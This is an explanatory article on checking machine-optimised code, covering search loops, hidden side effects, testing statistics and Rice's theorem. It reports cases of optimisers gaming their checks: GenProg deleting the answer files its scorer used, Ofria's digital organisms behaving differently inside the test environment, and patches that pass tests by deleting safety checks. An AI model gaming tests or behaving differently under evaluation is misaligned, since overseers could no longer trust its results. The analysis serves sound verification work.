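# Checking machine-optimised code that no person can follow

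## What machine-optimised code is and what counts as a hidden side effect

Machine-optimised code is code produced by an automated search that tries many variants of a program and keeps whichever scores best, usually on speed or size, whether or not a person can read it. The search normally starts from a reference program, the original, mostly human-written version whose behaviour the new code has to keep. Compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions, also make programs faster, but they apply a fixed set of transformations that preserve the program's meaning. A search can change anything, so someone has to check that the new code still behaves like the reference program.

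Machine-optimised code has to do the reference program's job and nothing else. Tests mostly compare results, so they can miss a program that returns the right result but also overwrites memory belonging to something else, or runs longer on some passwords than on others. Reading the code is not a reliable way to find these effects either, when hardly any line of it corresponds to anything in the source.

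### The search loop

*Evolutionary Improvement of Programs* (White, Arcuri and Clark, 2011) describes a complete loop of this kind. The system takes one C function and the range of inputs that function is likely to receive, then proceeds as follows.

1. It turns the function into a tree of operations and fills a starting population with copies, mutated copies or fragments of it, alongside random programs.
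2. It makes new candidates, a candidate being one variant that the search proposes, before acceptance or rejection. Mutation replaces, inserts or swaps a random part of a tree; crossover exchanges random branches between two trees.
3. It runs each candidate in an interpreter on about 200 test cases, with the original function supplying the right answers. The tests change as well: those that expose the most errors stay, and fresh ones from a pool of 2,000 replace the rest.
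4. It estimates how many machine instructions the candidate executes on a separate set of 100 inputs, using a processor simulator or a cheaper formula.
5. It combines errors and instruction count into one score, favours the better candidates as parents of the next generation, and goes back to step 2 until it has scored 50,000 candidates.

The score in step 5 is the fitness function, which decides what the search keeps. For a candidate with total error E and total instruction count C it is

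f = 128 · n(E) + n(C), where n(x) = x / (x + 1),

and lower is better. The function n squeezes any quantity into the range from 0 to 1. An error-free candidate therefore scores below 1 however slow it is, while a single unit of error already costs 64. Candidates that crash or do not compile get the worst possible value, 129.

On eight small functions, the search loop found faster versions that passed 1,000 fresh tests. In the most drastic case, it reduced a loop around a ten-way switch to "return 10 + a", which cut the instruction count over the test set from 143,000 to 2,000. GCC, a widely used compiler, did not make this simplification at its -O2 setting. But White and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the new code is equivalent to the original, and that a person must verify it. Their approach, which they call search and filter, is to make arbitrary changes and then try hard to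 tell the two programs apart.

### Where such code comes from today

The oldest source of machine-optimised code is the superoptimiser, a program that looks for the fastest or shortest instruction sequence that does the same work as a given one. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (Cabrera Arteaga, Donde and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Massalin's work of 1987, which listed instruction sequences from the shortest upwards and stopped at the first that performed the same function, using a quick probabilistic test to reject the rest. Later systems such as STOKE and CryptOpt replaced the exhaustive listing with random search. Souper, the superoptimiser used in the paper's experiments, passes each proposed replacement to a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Here, the formula is true for any input on which the old and new fragments differ.

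Evolutionary algorithms, such as White's, are another source of machine-optimised code. In the most active kind at present, a language model does the mutation and crossover. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, compared four such frameworks over 121 runs and found the same pattern of proposal, evaluation and feedback in all of them. The system prompt in another framework, *AgenticEvolve* (2026), reduces the aim to one number, for which "higher is better", and limits formal evaluation to a single file.

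The reference program can be a compiled binary instead of source code. *AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from compiled GPU kernels, which are small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor, and had only the original binary to compare each edited version against. A language model proposed edits to the machine instructions. Of 30 kernels from a public benchmark, 29 became faster, by a factor of 1.35 on average and 3.88 at best.

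### Why the structure of the source disappears

The scores in these loops measure errors, speed, size or some task result. Sensible variable names don't raise them, and neither does putting the steps in the order a person would explain them. The reference program's structure survives only where it happens to help the score or where no mutation has disturbed it yet.

One example comes from Souper. The reference program tried one number after another to find the smallest whose square ends in 269,696. The optimised version had 21 instructions instead of 45 and replaced the loop with the constant 25264, which is the correct answer. Nothing in the optimised code shows what problem the constant solves, so a reader has to redo the calculation to see why it is there.

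Length is another obstacle. The largest of White's eight functions had 94 lines, and many of its optimised versions were so bulky that they took a long time to analyse. Code from language models is less difficult to follow, since they tend to write in the style of human code and single lines may be readable. But Pelleriti and colleagues found that on mathematical tasks the best program typically had 1.7 times as many numeric constants as the starting program, and that adjusting such numbers was the most common kind of edit. A particular constant is then there because it scored well. The edit history does not explain much either, since about 30 per cent of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier.

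Machine-optimised code can still be readable. For example, "return 10 + a" is much clearer than the loop it replaced, though only by luck.

### Correct relative to what

A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, whether by tests, proof or review. The meaning of its verdict depends on several things that are easy to confuse. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in their paper on *LARK*, a system that proves GPU kernels correct.

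A specification states precisely what the code must and must not do. In LARK, a reference program written in the PyTorch machine-learning library serves as the specification and assigns an output to every permitted input. A machine model is the simulated or mathematical description of the hardware on which a score or a proof relies. It defines the states the machine can be in, what each operation does to them, in what order parallel threads run, and how the machine represents numbers. The interface fixes where in memory the inputs and outputs lie. A kernel K matches a specification S if, for every permitted input x and every starting state of the modelled machine that holds x, K finishes without a fault and the output region afterwards contains S(x).

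Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same declared output for every permitted input, but both can still be wrong. White's factorial function returned 0 for the input 34, because the true value overflows a 32-bit integer. The search added a condition that skipped the calculation for large inputs and fell through to a default "return 0" at the end of the test harness. The new code therefore agreed with the reference program on 34, and both were wrong. Nobody had written a specification that excluded such inputs.

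The machine model can be wrong too. White's group ran most candidates in Java although the target was compiled C, which is how the overflow behaviour became relevant. Their quick formula for estimating running time, a weighted sum of the operations a candidate executed, at first gave some operations negative weights. A candidate could then appear faster by doing more useless work, and the programs grew in trial runs. After the group forced the weights to be non-negative, the formula and the simulator still ranked a pair of candidates the same way in only 55 to 81 per cent of trials, depending on the function.

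### Hidden side effects

A hidden side effect is any effect of running the code, beyond its declared output, that the checker does not observe. Whether an effect is hidden therefore depends on the checker, so it is useful to know exactly what each checker compares.

For each test input, the checker built by Liu's group requires that floating-point outputs be close to those of the original binary, that integer data match bit for bit, and that guard regions around the allocated memory remain untouched. The group times a candidate only after it has passed. They call the resulting signal "non-hackable", which is too strong, since by their own account the equivalence extends only to the inputs and launch settings they evaluated. The checker also covers only floating-point outputs, integer data and the guard regions.

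Take a write outside the output buffer. A kernel that should fill 100 cells fills them correctly and then changes the 101st, which holds somebody else's data. If that cell lies in a guard region, Liu's checker rejects the kernel. The theorem in LARK does not exclude the write, because memory in its machine model has no limits and the theorem concerns only the contents of the output region. So a proof that covers every input can let through something that a marker value in the next cell would catch. (Proofs can close this gap with a frame condition, a list of the memory and registers that a program may change.)

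A proof can catch a data race that tests miss. A race occurs when two threads use the same memory cell, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. Zhang and colleagues describe a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that lacks one barrier, an instruction at which threads wait for each other. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. On a given GPU the reads may always finish first, so the kernel passes every test, even though the instruction set does not guarantee that order. LARK requires a separate proof that no race can occur, so it rejects the kernel.

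Extra memory use is a simpler side effect. A candidate might replace a calculation with a large table of stored answers, and a score based on errors and instruction counts, like White's, would record only the gain in speed. Liu's system rescans each edited kernel for its use of registers and on-chip memory, but it does this to declare those resources correctly, and its score rewards speed.

Rounding error appears in the output, but it counts as a hidden side effect when the checker's tolerance or arithmetic discards it. For example, in single-precision arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the added 1 is too small to register, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In exact arithmetic, both equal 1. LARK uses exact arithmetic and leaves rounding to tests.

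Running time can reveal a secret. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer for each correct character before it, so someone who times the check can guess the password one character at a time. This is a particular concern with optimised code because early exits, such as the shortcut in White's factorial function, improve a speed score.

Finally, code may depend on one particular chip, as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit did. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a software example in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements, so 16 of them read past its end. On three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, those reads returned zeros and raised no error, and NVIDIA's memory checker may miss them. The next generation may behave differently.

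### Three failures that people confuse

How often a checker accepts bad code depends heavily on what counts as bad. In a single-author preprint, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah (2026) re-examined 2,638 machine-generated kernels that their own system had accepted. The standard test in the field passed 1,487 kernels that Shah's stricter checker rejected, or 56 per cent of the total. The stricter checker rejects a kernel if it breaks any of twelve required properties, so a rejection alone does not show what kind of failure occurred.

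A hidden side effect may be a wrong output. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical mistakes in kernels and ran them through the usual kind of check, at one input size and with a loose tolerance. One kernel passed even though it multiplied negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01. It failed all 30 cases under a stricter comparison, so the remedy is a tighter tolerance. Because the bugs were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how often language models make such mistakes, only how well the check catches them.

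The output may also be right only under the test conditions. Another of Sarkar's kernels computed softmax, which turns a row of numbers into proportions that add up to one. When a row did not fill the kernel's working block, the kernel padded it with zeros and counted each zero as a real entry. It therefore gave correct results for rows of 256 but not for rows of 3. The checker has to test other inputs to find this fault, because no error tolerance would reveal it on rows that come out right. White's group had a similar problem with a function that classifies triangles, where the faster versions relied on a pattern in the script that generated the tests. The group noticed this only when reading the results, after all the experiments had finished.

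Code can also produce the right output and have an extra effect, which testing more inputs may not expose. Among ten kernels from published libraries, LARK rejected one, a human-written softmax from the llm.c project, because a thread read a cell that another thread was writing. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless in the current code, and an output test would pass the kernel on any input.

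## Reported cases of evolved designs and programs that exploited their tests

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes hardware rather than code, but the search that produced the circuit worked much like White's loop. Thompson analysed the circuit cell by cell and found that it depended on effects that do not appear in its circuit diagram. Other searches have exploited errors in simulators and scoring scripts.

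### Thompson's circuit

The experiment used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells. Software can change what the cells do and how they connect by writing to the chip's memory. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, but the search could use only a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits described the whole corner.

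The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy by letting the circuit time its input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas the two tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought that 100 cells could not distinguish periods so much longer than their own delays.

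Every candidate ran on the real chip. It received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and a measuring circuit added up the output voltage over each burst. If S₁ is the sum of the five readings for 1 kHz and S₁₀ the sum for 10 kHz, then

fitness ∝ | k₁ · S₁ − k₂ · S₁₀ |,

so the score rewards any large difference between the two outputs, in either direction, and ignores how the circuit produces it. The constants k₁ and k₂ are there because of an early exploit. With both set to 1, a circuit that simply connected its input to its output earned a small positive score, owing to slight frequency effects in the measuring equipment, and the search could not get past such circuits. Thompson then adjusted the constants until a plain connection scored zero.

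Each generation had 50 candidates. The best one survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from crossover and mutation, with 2.7 changed bits per candidate on average. After 220 generations the best circuit still more or less copied its input. By generation 2,550 it produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes vanished around generation 4,100, and he let the search run to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. The experiment took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent evaluating candidates at five seconds each.

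Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path that led to the output and removed from the diagram the cells and wires that were not on any of them, which were about half of the total. Next, a program picked cells at random and clamped them, holding each cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped. At the end, 32 cells were still unclamped.

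Some of these 32 cells had no connecting path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Clamping most of them caused only a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. But performance became much worse when Thompson clamped the function output of one cell, although that output led nowhere. Two active connections also ran through this cell. He suggested that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

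An engineer working only from the diagram would have removed those cells because they appear to have no effect on the output. The diagram represents every signal as 0 or 1, travelling only along the drawn connections. But the search scored designs on the physical chip, where signals can take other values and travel by other routes. A proof about the diagram would therefore not have covered the circuit that was tested.

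The clamping procedure also had a weakness. In one corner of the array, each clamp lowered the score by less than the measurement noise, so the program accepted them all, but their combined effect was quite noticeable. Thompson had to decide these cases himself by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Any checker with a tolerance can miss a cumulative loss in this way if it approves changes one by one and compares each version only with the one before it.

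During the search, the chip's case had been at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson tested it outside the range by heating the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and later by cooling it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. For a small fraction of the time, the circuit's output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and its output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts when the chip was cold. These errors are unsurprising because the circuit's only measure of time was the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature.

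He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations the search again produced a perfect circuit.

Later accounts describe the circuit as more fragile than these measurements show. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, states that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. The 1996 paper reports a working range of 10 degrees and no trial on a second chip. Thompson expected problems on other chips, and proposed scoring each candidate on about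 ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. However, the loss he demonstrated was moderate and came from moving the circuit to other cells a short distance away.

### An oscillator that received radio signals

Paul Layzell's experiments used fewer parts and produced stranger results. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave by itself. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so the circuit had to work without one. The search could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of programmable switches, and it scored each circuit on the physical board.

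Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, so he decided to reward any output at all to get the search started. With a for the strength of the output and f for its average frequency over 20 samples, the score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − | f_target − f |) if f is above 60 Hz, and
fitness = a otherwise.

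Here k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 samples, so their ratio rewards a steady frequency. Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up mains hum, the 50 Hz signal that British power lines induce in nearby electronics, instead of making its own wave, so he set the lower limit at 60 Hz to exclude the hum.

Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the same laboratory. The test took all 20 samples of the output within two milliseconds, and over so short a time the signals were steady enough to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch, which had a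 very high resistance. Many of the circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody held a hand close by.

The score did not depend on whether a circuit generated a wave or received it. A longer measurement might have shown that the frequency was unsteady. Switching off the computers would have been a more direct test, but the experimenters would first have had to suspect that the computers were the source.

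Other circuits depended on the laboratory in other ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After Layzell reloaded them, they worked with the iron on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits needed an initial charge that only this order left behind.

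Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. The best available simulation, which included all the stray capacitance expected in the physical circuit, did not oscillate, and nobody could say which effect missing from it made the real circuit work.

### Simulators with errors in their physics

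Thompson and Layzell scored candidates on real hardware, where physical effects outside the designer's model could help. In a simulation, candidates can instead score well through effects that don't exist in reality. Lehman and colleagues give several examples of this.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator at first computed their swimming with Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This was accurate enough for ordinary movements, but the errors added up in fast ones, and some creatures propelled themselves at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.

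A weight on a spring illustrates where the extra energy comes from. If the spring oscillates with angular frequency ω and the simulator uses steps of length Δt, the plain Euler method multiplies the total energy by

1 + (ω · Δt)²

at every step, although the energy of a real spring would stay the same or fall. For ω · Δt = 0.01 the gain is 0.01 per cent per step, which is easy to overlook. If the movement is ten times as fast, the gain is 1 per cent per step and the energy doubles in about 70 steps. A score that rewards speed will therefore favour rapid twitching, since that is where the method is least accurate.

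Sims's collision code also had an error. When a creature struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air, which helped creatures that were scored on jumping. Sims corrected both faults, and later creatures moved in physically possible ways.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that adjusted the length of its time steps to the number of cells in the robot. It used short steps for robots with many cells and, to save computing time, longer steps for robots with few cells, which were assumed not to need short ones. The search produced robots with very few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with an upward force. This force made the robots vibrate across the floor. The simulator did not model what happened between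 steps, and the robot's design determined how much was left out.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used a simulation to evolve software that would bring an aircraft to rest on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. Solutions scored well if they kept the forces on the aircraft and its pilot low. Forces too large for the simulator to store rolled over to zero, so some solutions that applied an enormous force received a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because the search produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, when he had expected it to take many generations.

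Fixing one gap in a test does not always prevent further exploits. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy formula that the physicists had vetted. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the formula did not forbid. After the physicists corrected the formula, the next result violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

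These simulators were adequate for the situations they were designed for, but the search moved outside those situations because errors in its favour raised the score as much as real improvements did. A machine model used to score code has the same weakness, as White's group found when some operations in their timing formula had negative weights. A model's accuracy on ordinary programs is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the programs that a search selects with it.

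### Scoring programs and test inputs

The GenProg system repairs faulty programs by evolution. Its user supplies tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues report a trial in which the faulty program was a sorting routine and the tests measured whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, presumably because no human programmer would need to be told this.

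In another project, the scoring program limited how much processor time each candidate program could use. Some candidates slept forever, which used no processor time, so they never reached the limit.

The most serious GenProg case involved a hidden side effect in the strict sense. The scoring program compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which it read from text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers looked, the programs were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring program gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. The scores alone did not show which candidate had deleted the files.

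An evolved neural network also won by damaging other programs in a student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The game was five in a row on an unlimited board. The network could request moves at extremely distant positions, and it won many games by doing so straight away. Its opponents enlarged their internal copy of the board to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed. The crashes counted as forfeits, and the score recorded them only as wins.

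Charles Ofria's research on digital organisms illustrates a risk of testing programs in a separate environment. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. In one experiment, Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose after staying constant for a while.

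This happened because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs passed the test, however fast they copied themselves elsewhere, so they survived and spread. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Copying rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. An organism that performed them half of the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then spread in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

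A program can exploit a test without knowing about it. Ofria's check decided which organisms survived, so it acted as a second fitness function that favoured organisms that were slow under test over fast ones. Any checker that a search consults thousands of times also acts as a fitness function, unlike a single check of a finished program with tests that played no part in the search.

### How these cases came to be known

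Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, which is a strength, but the editors were looking for surprising stories, and nobody counted the searches that produced no surprises.

Thompson's circuit alone refutes the assumption that a cell without a path to the output cannot matter, and the deleted files alone prove that a candidate can corrupt the standard a scoring program measures it against. But no number of such cases can show how common they are. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the abundance of their examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may be true, but examples selected for being surprising cannot establish it. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners, which would be a better start,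 though it would still rely on people's own reports.

According to the editors, most researchers treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the fault and publish only the final experiment, so ordinary exploits tend to go unrecorded while amusing ones circulate as stories.

The reported cases include only exploits that somebody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and the deleted files were discovered because perfect scores appeared all at once. A fault that made a program look 5 per cent faster would probably have attracted less attention.

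A suspicious result can also turn out to be valid. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for forwarding one of several input signals, and the set seemed too small to do the job. His team expected to find an error in the scoring, but when they tested the rules on every possible case, all the outputs were correct. The rules needed fewer conditions because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. They would presumably work only in software that keeps to the same order.

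### GenProg's repairs re-examined

Measuring how often a search returns bad code requires checking every result in a set chosen in advance. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) did this in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* for GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. All three propose patches, which are changes to a program meant to remove a fault, and are supposed to accept a patch only if the patched program gives the correct output on every test. Earlier publications had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 faults in real software.

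Many accepted patches did not pass the tests. For 37 of the 55 faults for which GenProg reported patches, none of those patches gave the correct output even on the test inputs. Some test scripts ignored the output and checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, the number a program returns to indicate that it finished normally. A program can return 0 even when its output is wrong.

Qi and colleagues then checked whether the patches that passed, which they call plausible, had removed the fault. They backed every verdict that a patch was incorrect with a test that exposed the error.

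| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Faults reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Faults with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Faults with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Plausible patches that only delete something | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 |

The last row counts patches equivalent to a single deletion, which means removing a line or block of code or inserting a statement that exits the function or program early. Many of these patches looked more complicated. A deletion passes if the tests, other than the one that exposes the fault, exercise the removed code only lightly. Qi's group found that plausible patches eliminated useful functions and introduced integer and buffer overflows, which attackers can exploit. Some patches deleted a critical safety check.

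People who worked with such patches may not have noticed that they were incorrect. An earlier experiment found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues think this is plausible because deleted code leaves little to maintain, but they found no indication of whether any of the developers thought the patches were incorrect.

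These figures do not carry over directly to machine-optimised code. In program repair, the original program is wrong on at least one input, so it cannot serve as a reference there, and the search has little besides the tests to guide it. Someone who optimises a working program can compare the new version with the old one on as many inputs as time allows. The figures also describe systems from before 2015 and one set of supposed faults, 36 of which were really deliberate changes of functionality. However, the tendency to delete code may well be stronger in optimisation, because deleted code takes no time to run. Removing a safety check that no test triggers makes the program faster without causing any test to fail.

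To see how much the deletions explained, Qi's group built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 faults and correct ones for 3, at least as good a result as any of the three older systems achieved. Kali can produce correct patches because the right repair is occasionally a deletion.

They also reran GenProg on the faults for which it had produced incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and additional tests that those patches failed. It produced no patches. One explanation is that GenProg's search space rarely contained a correct patch. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's. The other explanation is that the score gave the search too little guidance. For most faults only one test failed at the outset, so a candidate that didn't pass that test scored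 no better than the unrepaired program, and the search had no partial successes to build on.

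## What theory says a check can and cannot establish

A single failing test proves a program wrong, so Qi's group could use such tests to show that some of GenProg's patches were incorrect. Passing tests prove a program right only if they cover every permitted input. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is right.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour rather than its text. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Giving the same outputs as a particular reference program is such a property, so functional equivalence is undecidable in this sense.

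The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1937 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program A and input i, whether A eventually halts on i or runs forever. (If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.) Suppose there were a perfect equivalence checker for a reference program R, and that R gives an answer on at least one input. The checker would solve Turing's problem as follows.

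1. Take any program A and any input i.
2. Write a new program T. Given an input x, T first runs A on i and throws away the result, then computes R(x).
3. Ask the checker whether T is equivalent to R. Nobody has to run T.
4. If A halts on i, T always reaches its second part and gives the same answers as R. If A runs forever, T never answers at all. The verdict on T therefore settles whether A halts on i.

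Turing proved that no program can decide in general whether another program halts, so a perfect checker cannot exist. The same argument rules out a perfect detector of hidden side effects. A program T could run a program A inside a simulated memory and then overwrite a cell that belongs to another program. T reaches that write only if A halts, so a perfect detector of such writes would reveal whether A halts.

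The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could run a program until it halts or repeats a state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Short fragments without loops are far easier to check, and solvers can decide whether many of them are equivalent.

### Rejecting whatever remains undecided

A checker cannot be right about every program, but it can be right every time it accepts one. To do this, it must reject any candidate it cannot show to be equivalent to the reference program. At the extreme, a checker that accepts only exact copies of the reference program never accepts a bad candidate, but it is useless for optimisation. Better checkers accept more good candidates and still no bad ones. Some require a proof with each candidate, since checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. Others allow only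 programs of a restricted form, such as those whose loops run a fixed number of times.

As a result, some correct candidates fail the check. This is usually tolerable in optimisation because the search can generate another candidate, and the reference program still works if none passes.

The guarantee no longer holds if a checker also accepts cases it has only partly examined. In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to rewrite compiled functions, and accepted a rewrite only if it passed a set of tests and two solver-based verifiers. The verifiers followed each loop for at most four iterations, so they could accept a rewrite that first went wrong on the fifth.

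### What n passing tests establish

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs. If a tester draws n inputs independently at random, the probability that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A program with failure rate p passes n independent random tests with a probability of about e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if all n tests pass, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the 1,000 fresh tests that White's group used, the limit is 0.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence means that a program with a failure rate of 3/n or more would pass all n tests at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that 95 per cent of the programs that pass have failure rates below the limit.

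The result also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Shypula and colleagues describe, for example, a rewrite of a function named smtp_is_end. The original returns a non-zero value if a line of text starts with a full stop followed by a carriage return or line feed, but the rewrite always returns 0. If a tester chose every byte uniformly at random, the two versions would differ on one input in 32,768, and the tester would need about 98,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of noticing. In a mail server the rewrite would fail on every message, because the e-mail protocol SMTP marks the end of a message with a full stop alone on a line.

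Random testing has almost no chance of finding some faults. If a single 64-bit value triggers a fault, a machine that runs a billion tests per second needs about 585 years to try all the values. After a full year of random tests, the chance of having found that value is still below 0.2 per cent. The 3/n rule still holds, because the failure rate is tiny, but a low failure rate gives no protection against an attacker who knows the value and can send it every time.

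### What selection does to the guarantee

The 3/n rule is for one program, chosen without regard to the tests. A search tries many programs and keeps those that pass. Take a candidate that fails on one input in 1,000. It passes 10,000 independent tests with probability

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

so for a single program, 10,000 passes would be strong evidence against such a fault. But if a search tries a million candidates of this kind, about 45 of them can be expected to pass. Each of the 45 fails more than three times as often as the 3/n rule would allow.

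The share of passing programs that are faulty depends on how many of the million candidates are correct. If 1,000 are correct, about 4 per cent of those that pass are faulty. If only 10 are correct, the share is about 82 per cent. Searching for speed makes this worse because skipping checks saves time, so one of the 45 faulty programs may well be the fastest even when 1,000 correct ones also pass.

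The faults that survive testing are rare. A candidate that fails on one input in 100 has practically no chance of passing 10,000 tests. The chance is 37 per cent if it fails on one input in 10,000, and 90 per cent if it fails on one in 100,000.

More tests can make up for selection, as long as the candidates do not depend on them. For M candidates, the chance that any program with failure rate p passes is at most M · (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a limit of about

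ln(M / 0.05) / n.

For M = 1, this is the 3/n rule. The limit grows slowly with M, and for a million candidates it is about 17/n. In an evolutionary search, however, test scores decide which candidates become parents, so later candidates depend on the tests. At worst, a candidate stores the right answers to the test inputs and fails on every other input. A limit that holds however the search proceeds has to count every program the search could have produced. The table gives the results for a million passing tests.

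| What the limit has to cover | Limit for n tests | Failure rate after 1,000,000 passes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One program, chosen without the tests | 3/n | 1 in 330,000 |
| Ten programs, chosen without the tests | 5.3/n | 1 in 190,000 |
| A million programs, chosen without the tests | 17/n | 1 in 59,000 |
| Any program of up to 1,000 bytes | 5,550/n | 1 in 180 |

Fresh tests restore the figure in the first row. Once the search has ended with one final candidate, a tester draws new inputs that played no part in producing it. Because the search can no longer adapt the candidate to these inputs, the calculation for a single program applies, however many candidates came before. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 again has only a 0.000045 chance of passing 10,000 tests.

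This works only once. If the candidate fails and the search continues with the same tests, each new faulty candidate is another chance for one to pass, and after a million attempts about 45 will have passed, as before. The guarantee weakens gradually, and ten attempts raise the limit only from 3/n to 5.3/n, provided the search learns nothing from the failures. If it learns which inputs failed, those inputs become part of its training material, so people who run hidden test suites for GPU kernels have to limit what they report back.

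Fresh tests also share any bias in how the inputs are generated. The triangle classifiers from White's group exploited a pattern in the script that generated the tests, so they could pass any number of new tests from that script.

### Why faults stay silent

Measurements show that a random change to a program does not usually break it visibly, although many programmers expect it to. If it did, few faulty candidates would have low failure rates, and the calculations above would matter less.

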